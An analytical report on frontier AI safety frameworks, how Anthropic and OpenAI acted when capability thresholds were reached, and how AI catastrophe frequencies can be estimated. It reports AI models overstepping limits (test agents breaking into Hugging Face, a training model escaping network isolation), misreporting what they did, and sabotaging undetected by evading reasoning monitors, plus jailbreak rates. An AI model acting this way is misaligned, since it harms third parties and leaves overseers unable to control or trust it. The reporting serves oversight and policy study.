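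Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. If developers normally use 3 times as much computation each year and make their methods 3 times as efficient, effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two years of progress in one year would therefore mean growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 2 × 9 = 18. A precise threshold is of little use if people disagree about what to measure. Anthropic revised this one in April and again in July 2026, and said it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

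METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, has a threshold that would be easier to check. A model reaches it when it can succeed half the time at offensive cybersecurity challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Two testing teams could still disagree about which challenges to use, but they could compare their results.

None of these thresholds is a limit on risk. SaferAI found that no company expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and none scored above 10% on that point. Google DeepMind said that it did not attach risk acceptance criteria to its misalignment thresholds, which it considered exploratory.

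### Who acts, and by when?

Anthropic is unusually clear about who makes decisions. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who implements the policy, approve each Risk Report and the resulting decisions. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that rival models already pose, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

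Most of Anthropic's deadlines are for documents. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. OpenAI likewise decides every six months whether to update its safety report on its most capable models, and it records material changes to its governance framework within 30 days.

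Neither company sets a fixed time for repairing a failed safeguard, whereas a nuclear reactor's operator has 72 hours to fix a broken backup generator. Anthropic says it will keep its safeguards as described in its Risk Reports or disclose the differences, generally in a later report, so the public could learn of a lapse months afterwards.

Deadlines for safeguards matter most after a model is released. If OpenAI must reduce the risk to an acceptable level before it can sell a model, it already has a reason to act quickly. Once people are using the model, OpenAI earns revenue while it delays, and the public remains exposed to the risk.

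Many of the actions are also optional. Google DeepMind lists safeguards that its response "may include" once a model crosses a threshold. xAI says it may temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Meta's commitment to stop development is firmer, but it applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the listed scenarios. It would not cover a model that did the same damage as a rival's.

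Anthropic's table of thresholds needs careful reading, because it has two columns of safeguards. One contains what the company plans to do itself. The other contains what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following that column on its own. It promises to delay development where necessary in two situations:

- It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.
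- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. This makes the two situations poor triggers, although the company also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

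OpenAI has an exception for competition too. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Before that year's update, OpenAI had said it would release nothing above "medium risk". When companies judge risk against their competitors, small increases add up. If five companies in turn release models that each raise the total risk by 10%, every company can truthfully say it added little, but the total goes up by 61%.

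In its index, the Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It added that the advisory group "may" review these decisions and that a board committee may oversee them. OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

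### What California and the EU require

Under SB 53, large developers must review their published frameworks every year. They must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and they may not make materially false statements about those risks, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. According to National Law Review, they must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines are firmer than the ones the companies set for themselves, but they start only after an incident.

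A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. SaferAI points out that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less. If one developer writes that it will restore a failed monitor within four hours and another writes that it will respond appropriately, only the first risks an obvious breach.

A minimum level of detail would reduce this advantage, but California has not yet set one. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer on implementing the law, lists the detail of frameworks among the choices the state faces, along with which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Singer and his co-authors support the law's basic arrangement, in which companies design their own risk management and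 disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. They also say that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. New York and Illinois have followed a similar approach, so California's choices could affect how their laws work.

The European Union's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring an action table. METR based its template mainly on the Code, and it shows what a developer has to supply for each serious risk:

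- tiers that describe what a model can do, with at least one tier beyond its current models
- the safety and security measures for each tier
- an explanation of how the company decides whether the risk is acceptable
- an estimate of when its models will reach the higher tiers

If the risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. In METR's template, the developer repeats the full assessment at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. METR warns that the Code does not prescribe the template's example tiers and that the template's suggested safeguards may be insufficient.

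Under the Code, each developer decides how much risk is acceptable. In its governance framework, written partly to comply with the Code, OpenAI promises to keep risks within "acceptable levels" but doesn't define them. Two companies with identical tiers could therefore accept very different risks.

OpenAI may soon have to apply the rule about an unreached tier. The highest cyber tier in its governance framework, Tier 3, covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help, which closely matches the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. If Astra belongs in Tier 3, OpenAI needs to add a Tier 4 so that its framework still has a tier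 no model has reached.

### Grades from two outside groups

SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups, which were risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed every score. They judged only the written frameworks, so the scores don't measure how carefully a company manages risk in practice or whether it keeps its commitments.

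The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on a wider range of practices, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. Its index has a separate grade for safety frameworks.

| Developer | SaferAI: overall | SaferAI: risk analysis and evaluation | Future of Life Institute: safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
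| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | D |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | Not graded |

NVIDIA and Cohere have the two lowest scores in the table for risk analysis, although they are the companies that rate both likelihood and severity. SaferAI gave more credit for measurable thresholds, matching safeguards and a policy of halting when the safeguards fall short. Likelihood and severity ratings are therefore a small part of what a framework needs, and a company can complete a risk matrix without committing to any action.

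Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

The two groups broadly agree on the ranking, but their assessments aren't fully independent. The institute grades safety frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI's study. Its reviewers gave a D− to Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, neither of which has published a full framework, and the institute says those ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. xAI, which does have a framework, scored only slightly higher.

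SaferAI calculated that a company using the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall. It would score 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four groups of criteria. Most companies could improve a great deal by adopting each other's practices, but they couldn't get a limit on risk this way because none of them has set one.

### Should a framework state a limit?

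Siméon Campos, who co-wrote SaferAI's study, raised this problem in October 2023, soon after Anthropic published its first policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had defined safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Campos objected that the company had not properly specified its risk thresholds. Without a stated level of acceptable risk, nobody outside the company could judge whether the safeguards were strong enough.

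SaferAI's study gives two reasons for stating a risk limit. A company that chooses safeguards without one has still decided how much risk to accept, but outsiders can't easily see or challenge that decision. A stated limit also makes it obvious when a company weakens its standards. If a developer raised its limit from 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 10,000, anyone could see that it now accepted ten times the risk. It is much harder to judge whether "meaningful uplift" means more this year than last year.

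Developers reply that the science isn't ready. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. When it fixed more of the details in advance, it found some of them counterproductive. For example, a three-month testing schedule led its teams to test more often but less thoroughly. The Frontier Model Forum treats thresholds as prompts for closer inspection, which also leaves the main decision until later.

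This is a reasonable defence of leaving out a frequency. SaferAI partly accepts it, conceding that low scores may be natural in such a young field and that its criteria are an aspiration taken from industries with decades of practice. A made-up probability could also do harm by making a guess look like a measurement.

It doesn't explain the other gaps. Anthropic can set a deadline for repairing a broken filter, and Google DeepMind can name the person who can stop a release, without knowing how often AI will cause a pandemic. OpenAI's position is even harder to defend, because the company says it already estimates the probability of several of these harms. It could publish the ranges, however wide, along with the level at which it would refuse to release a model.

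## What developers did when their thresholds were reached

Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to act on thresholds that they wrote themselves. The table shows four cases from 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Threshold | What the developer concluded | What it had promised | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic's threshold for helping people with basic training make chemical, biological or similar weapons | Could not rule it out | Stronger safeguards and security, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) | Released the model under ASL-3, after narrowing the security standard |
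| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI's "High" level in biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence, but treated it as High | Safeguards before release | Released it with safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI's "High" level in cyber | Could not rule it out | Safeguards before release | Released it with safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | OpenAI's "Critical" level in cyber | Could not rule it out on 7 August; confirmed it on 1 September | A halt to development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards | Paused some of the work, then began the release on 3 September |

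In all four cases, the developer first acted because it was unsure whether the model was over the threshold. It later concluded that the model was over the threshold in only one case, Astra.

### Acting on doubt

A developer that adds safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold follows a stricter rule than one that waits for a measured crossing. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50% on some test, a model scores 46%, and repeat runs differ by up to 8 points. The first developer would add safeguards, while the second would do nothing yet. Under the stricter rule, the company has to show that its model is below the threshold. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, by contrast, the regulator seemed to want proof of danger before ordering a shutdown.

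Anthropic was able to act quickly in 2025 because it had started early. It described its planned ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it needed them, according to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The planned safeguards included real-time filters on requests and answers, slower checks afterwards, and a procedure for patching new jailbreaks. Holden Karnofsky, who later led a rewrite of the policy, thinks Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without the policy, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities.

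On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic relaxed the security half of ASL-3. It changed a footnote so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and Karnofsky says that stopping skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. That may be right, but when a company relaxes a requirement a week before it applies, outsiders can't tell whether it was correcting a mistake or avoiding a delay. A rule that such changes apply only to later models would remove this doubt.

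Anthropic had made a similar change to a deadline before. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, then extended the limit to six months.

Karnofsky also reports that more than nine months after ASL-3 took effect, and after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, but the safeguards stayed in place. A rule triggered by uncertainty can stay in force until the uncertainty is resolved, so whoever writes one should decide what evidence would be enough to lift it.

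OpenAI's two High cases followed much the same course. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, OpenAI announced the safeguards, tests and security controls it was preparing, which served the purpose of an alert level. It then treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology that July and GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity the following February, both times as a precaution. These commitments were fairly easy to keep because they required extra work before a release but allowed the release to go ahead.

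Developers did not always act when they were unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had another threshold, AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. It published a similar document anyway, a report on the risk of sabotage.

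The episode still exposes a weakness in the trigger. If the company's experts think there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, one executive could honestly say that they can't rule it out and another that it probably hasn't. A developer should write down how much doubt is enough to activate the trigger. Anthropic never had to settle the question for AI R&D-4, because it abolished that threshold two weeks later.

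### What Anthropic removed from its policy in February 2026

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In practice this meant pausing if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. GovAI lists other changes:

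- Protection of models against theft by state hackers became a recommendation for the whole industry. It had been Anthropic's own commitment.
- Anthropic now specifies safeguards only for the next level of capability, where it used to specify them for two.
- A single threshold, for models that double the speed of AI progress, replaced AI R&D-4 and the threshold above it.
- Radiological and nuclear weapons no longer appear.

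Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and added new duties. It must publish regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals. It must also make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and cost about the same.

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the total risk depends on what every developer does, so if the careful ones stopped, the least careful would determine the pace of development and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

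Karnofsky focused more on how the old policy worked inside the company. He thought that declaring a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, perhaps for years, because it couldn't otherwise have secured models against state hackers in time. The company's leaders thought models might cross those thresholds within two years. He says there was enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

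He also doubted that a pause by one company would achieve much. He expected a long "grey zone" in which a developer could neither show that the risk was low nor convince others that it was high. If the company paused then, he thought, rivals would carry on and governments might conclude that it had raised a false alarm. He preferred ambitious but achievable goals because employees would take them seriously.

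The point about pressure is strong, and it applies to any action level that requires a burdensome action. But Anthropic could have addressed it by having someone else make the judgement, as in US nuclear regulation, where the regulator's own inspectors rate a plant's faults. Instead, Anthropic dropped the action and continued to make the judgement itself. Version 3.2, in April, moved slightly towards outside judgement by letting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a Risk Report.

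### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic's old commitment always had an exception. GovAI notes that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 exception was broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

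In his critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the new policy goes much further than this exception, because it lets Anthropic cross a threshold first rather than only follow a careless rival over it. He also argues that people relied on the earlier promise when deciding how far to trust the company.

There is good evidence that people had reason to believe Anthropic's policy was binding. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had told a critic that the conditions under which Anthropic committed to pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since said he meant that the policy stated the conditions clearly, and that he had not claimed they would never change.

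Habryka nevertheless thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he believes the company should be accountable for having made the promise. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, conceded that the company had misjudged how policy and coordination between developers would turn out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI developers, said he had never believed in the policy at all.

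GovAI's researchers were negative about the change at first but became more positive. They thought that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report that admits a high risk and then justifies a release will attract less attention. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without copying the new reports. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a strict one that the company wouldn't follow.

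That preference is reasonable, provided the company then does more to get the rules it says it needs, a point GovAI also makes. If only regulation can solve a collective action problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. It could also have made inexpensive promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

The argument continued into the autumn. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included version 3.0 in a list of nine criticisms of the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of costly decisions, including strict filtering of biology requests and a delay to its Mythos model. Those decisions suggest that Anthropic will accept some losses for safety, but they don't help outsiders predict what it will do next time, which was the purpose of the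 old commitment.

By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the Roadmap's goals, although one was only to launch some security research projects. A harder goal, due by 1 January 2027, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's public reward scheme combined. Anthropic was only moderately confident of meeting it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with rewards it had offered between April and September. This supports Karnofsky's view that achievable goals get work done, but only modestly, because Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

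Anthropic has made smaller revisions since. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but did not require it to. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest.

In November 2026, the Swedish news site Techkoll reported in *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* that Anthropic had activated part of its safety framework shortly before its stock market listing. Techkoll used AI to write the article and based the claim on the headline and introduction of a Financial Times report. This is too little information to judge whether Anthropic did what it had promised.

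### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's thresholds did not cover this because they are based on what a model can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and they mostly determine what OpenAI must do before a release. The break-in was an unauthorised action that took place during OpenAI's own research.

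OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the breach. It hadn't applied its monitoring to all research in which models used tools, because it considered other work riskier. So the company had a suitable safeguard, but no rule required it where the breach happened.

OpenAI then improvised a fairly drastic response. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it took these steps:

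- It immediately stopped its most capable models from running in research if they could execute code or use tools with internet access.
- It reviewed each piece of work separately before letting it resume.
- It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

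OpenAI also wrote new rules for isolating its research systems, expanded its monitoring, and set time limits for responding to alerts. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. No published rule required OpenAI to take on this extra computing.

But nobody outside the company could have predicted how long the pause would last or what would end it. OpenAI worked out the restart conditions during the pause, when it had a strong commercial reason to resume soon. The large run resumed on 28 August under the new requirements, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

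### Astra reaches the Critical level

The second trigger came while OpenAI was still dealing with the first. On 7 August it announced that, based on early tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cyber, a conclusion it had come to the night before. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach. A model reaches the Critical level if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

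OpenAI later published substantial evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed ones, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Working with experts, Astra also found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether two kinds of software count as "many" systems, and it took the more cautious view.

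Whether OpenAI took the action it had promised is harder to assess. It had said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing the Astra work that didn't yet meet its stricter security rules. On 18 August, it was still putting those rules into practice, many Astra tasks remained paused, and some Astra training was continuing.

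On a generous reading, OpenAI kept its promise because each piece of work stopped until it complied, but a stricter reading would have required all work to stop until OpenAI had finished writing the rules. The dispute arises because OpenAI reached the threshold without having listed the safeguards that a Critical model would need.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, and said in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for release. At first, it limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model would go first to selected organisations and reach paying ChatGPT users within days.

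Some safeguards look much better than before. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards have to catch the rest. OpenAI also set up bait to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when its task was very hard or impossible. Astra did so in none of these tests, compared with 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol when it ran without its normal safeguards.

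OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI points out that Astra misbehaved less overall, which may well outweigh the weaker monitoring. But OpenAI made that judgement itself, about a model it wanted to sell, and it had not published a level of monitoring failure that would have stopped the release.

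### A second pause and a shelved model

On 20 September 2026, a research model in training got past the network isolation that OpenAI had tightened after the Hugging Face breach and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. As in July, OpenAI paused because of an incident, not because a model had reached a capability threshold.

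Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was meant to follow Astra within weeks. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who gave two reasons. The model was less honest than its predecessor in telling users what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

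OpenAI's decision to hold back the model was about behaviour, since none of its capability thresholds covers deception or exceeding instructions. The decision is encouraging because OpenAI held back a finished model based on its own tests, before any accident. It is weaker evidence of how the company would treat a model that customers liked. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also lost less than if it had cancelled a whole generation, because it had released Astra less than a month earlier and hopes to train later models from the same base.

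### Which promises held?

Anthropic and OpenAI both took the promised action when it allowed them to release a model with extra safeguards, but they were less reliable when they had promised to stop. Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment before any model had triggered it, and OpenAI interpreted its promised halt at the Critical level as selective. Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard just before applying it.

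Developers improvised the clearest stops. OpenAI's two pauses followed incidents, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over behaviour that its thresholds didn't measure. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a written policy. These events don't refute him, since the delays lasted weeks and none came from a written trigger alone. But they show that developers can stop expensive work at short notice, which weakens the excuse that a stopping rule is impractical.

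OpenAI has not yet turned its improvised measures into a new framework that outsiders can check. The new Preparedness Framework it promised in August had apparently not appeared by the start of December. It is also unclear who inside the company will apply it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

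In the meantime, OpenAI has introduced safety cases, structured and evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough to train or release. Mowshowitz reports that under OpenAI's guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve training. He would also include the board and some technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one layer of management.

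OpenAI has also proposed industry-wide limits, under which a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before a model passed each set level of capability. It suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that these scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify its published scores, because they come from internal code. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

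## Estimating how often an AI harm would occur

Filling in a risk matrix requires an estimate of how often a catastrophe would occur. The thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI reached in 2025 and 2026 did not require one, because they depended on what a model could do. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a frequency, and even a few would not be enough for a reliable estimate, because attackers adapt and models change.

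Unlike a failing generator, a criminal can choose the moment that would do the most damage, and can reword a request that a model refuses and try again. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Anthropic's filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in a test with 10,000 prompts. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, someone who tried 50 times would have an 89% chance of getting through at least once. The chance might be higher for someone who learns from each refusal, and would be lower for someone who keeps repeating a bad idea. Anyone who succeeds can also share the method, so a measured rate may be badly wrong a month later.

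Developers also release new models faster than incident records accumulate. OpenAI planned to follow Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks, so even a year of incidents would mostly involve weaker models than the one a developer is about to release.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a research workshop, describes another difficulty, which would exist even without attackers. Traditional risk assessment assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system could fail. For language models, that list will have gaps because they operate in open-ended settings, their reasoning is opaque, and they can fail in ways that hide the error.

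### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose a system has the same chance, p, of causing a disaster every year, and each year is independent. The chance of n years without a disaster is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is about p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the probability after n trials with no event. A hundred years without an event support a claim that the risk is below 3% a year. Supporting a claim that it is below one in a million a year takes about 3 million system-years without an event. A manufacturer with 100,000 identical pumps in service could collect that many in 30 years.

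Having many users does little to help an AI developer show that a disaster is very unlikely worldwide. With 700 million people using leading AI systems, the industry accumulates 3 million user-years in less than two days. If no disaster occurs in that time, the record supports only a limit of one disaster per million users per year, which would allow 700 disasters a year among 700 million users. To show from the record alone that the worldwide rate is below one in a million a year, the industry would need 3 million years of worldwide use without a disaster, with models that stayed the same.

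Software engineers faced this problem in the early 1990s, when aircraft makers were handing flight controls over to computers. NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined it in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The usual aviation target was one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Testing one computer to that standard would take 3 billion hours by the 3/n rule, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand computers at once would still take about 340 years.

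Butler and Finelli also considered a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will rarely fail together. But showing that the failures are independent enough would take an equally impossible amount of testing. A 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already found that programs by separate teams failed on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. Similarly, two AI safeguards that each miss 1 attack in 100 will together let through 1 in 10,000 only if their misses are independent. A developer that uses one language model to monitor another should expect the same difficulty in showing this, particularly if both were trained on similar text.

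Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two researchers in software reliability, approached the question from the other direction in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what someone who starts with no opinion about a failure rate should believe after a clean run. If the system has worked for a time t, the chance that it works for a further time s is

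t/(t + s)

When s equals t, the probability is one half. So a model that has been in use for six months without a catastrophe has, on that evidence alone, an even chance of going the next six months without one, and about a 9% chance of going the next five years without one.

Almost everyone doubts that the danger from today's models is that high, and they may have good reasons, such as the difficulty of growing a pathogen in a laboratory. If so, their confidence comes almost entirely from those reasons rather than from the six-month record. A developer who cites a clean record as evidence of very low risk should therefore give those reasons so that a reviewer can check them.

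### Building an estimate from parts

Nuclear engineers also had too few accidents to estimate their frequency directly, and they partly solved this problem with probabilistic risk assessment. They break an accident that has never happened into steps that have happened before, estimate how likely each step is, and combine the estimates. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches according to which safety systems work. A fault tree starts with the accident and traces it back to its causes.

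For example, suppose a plant loses power from the grid once in ten years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power with a frequency of 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100, or once in 100,000 years. Analysts can estimate this frequency without waiting for a total power loss. But if contaminated fuel also stops both generators 1 time in 1,000, the frequency rises to about once in 9,000 years. An analyst who overlooked this shared cause would underestimate the frequency by a factor of eleven.

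Attackers deliberately create conditions that make several AI safeguards fail together. A person skilled enough to get past a model's filters is probably also better than average at evading the checks on new accounts, so multiplying the two failure rates will underestimate how often an attack gets past both.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a version of the method for AI and identifies three obstacles: AI systems adapt to new contexts, their workings are hard to see, and some of their abilities have no historical precedent. Assessors search methodically for high-consequence risks instead of picking hazards that people already talk about, which should reduce the number of missing branches. The probability of each branch still has to come from data or judgement.

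### SaferAI's cyber models

SaferAI, the group that scored the companies' frameworks, has made the most detailed public attempt to fill in those numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

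Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for a world in which attackers got no useful help from AI. One scenario covers criminal groups of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their files, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The researchers assumed that 700 crews rent ransomware from larger gangs, that about 200 of these are ten-person groups, and that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size. They then assumed that 40% of the groups attacking such companies both steal and encrypt files, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw, which leaves about 10 groups.

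They then estimated each group's attack attempts per year in three ways. Staff time gave 150, past successes gave 350, and the income a gang would need to stay together gave 400. They chose 200. To get the chance of success, they multiplied the chances of completing each step, such as getting in, running malicious code and moving to other computers, which gave 6.4%. With 10 groups and damage of about $0.8 million per success, the total is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or $102 million a year.

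These figures are very uncertain. The researchers put the number of groups between 1 and 40 and the attempts per group between 75 and 500, with a 5% chance that the true value is below each range and a 5% chance that it is above. Multiplying the ends gives 75 to 20,000 attempts a year, which is too wide for a 90% range because both estimates are unlikely to be at their extremes together. If the two errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the top of the 90% range for attempts is still about sixty times the bottom. That covers nearly two rows of a matrix in which each row spans a factor of ten, even though the crime is common and has thousands of known victims, and the estimate does not yet account for AI.

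To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used two sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers invited took part. The experts looked at a task and estimated each factor, assuming attackers had an AI that could solve it. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. Each expert made about 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again.

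This took so much time that the nine experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, answer as five invented specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. A computer then drew random values from one expert's ranges at a time, multiplied them, and repeated this many times to produce a range for the total.

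The table gives some of the simulated specialists' estimates for the ransomware scenario, assuming the attackers have the best AI available in late 2025.

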